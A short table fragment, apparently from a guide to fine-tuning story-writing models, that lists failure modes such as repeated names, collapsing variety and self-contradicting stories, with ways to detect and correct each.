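| A name, image or opening spreads | Count the stories that contain it across 200 prompts, before and after training | Penalise the feature only when it becomes too common |
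| Entropy falls, or stories for one prompt converge | Have readers compare sets of five stories | Strengthen the penalty on drift, stop earlier or reward variety within the set |
| Stories begin well and then contradict themselves | Measure the judge's detection rate on planted errors, then check a list of facts for each story | Have the scorer read whole stories, and reward consistency separately |
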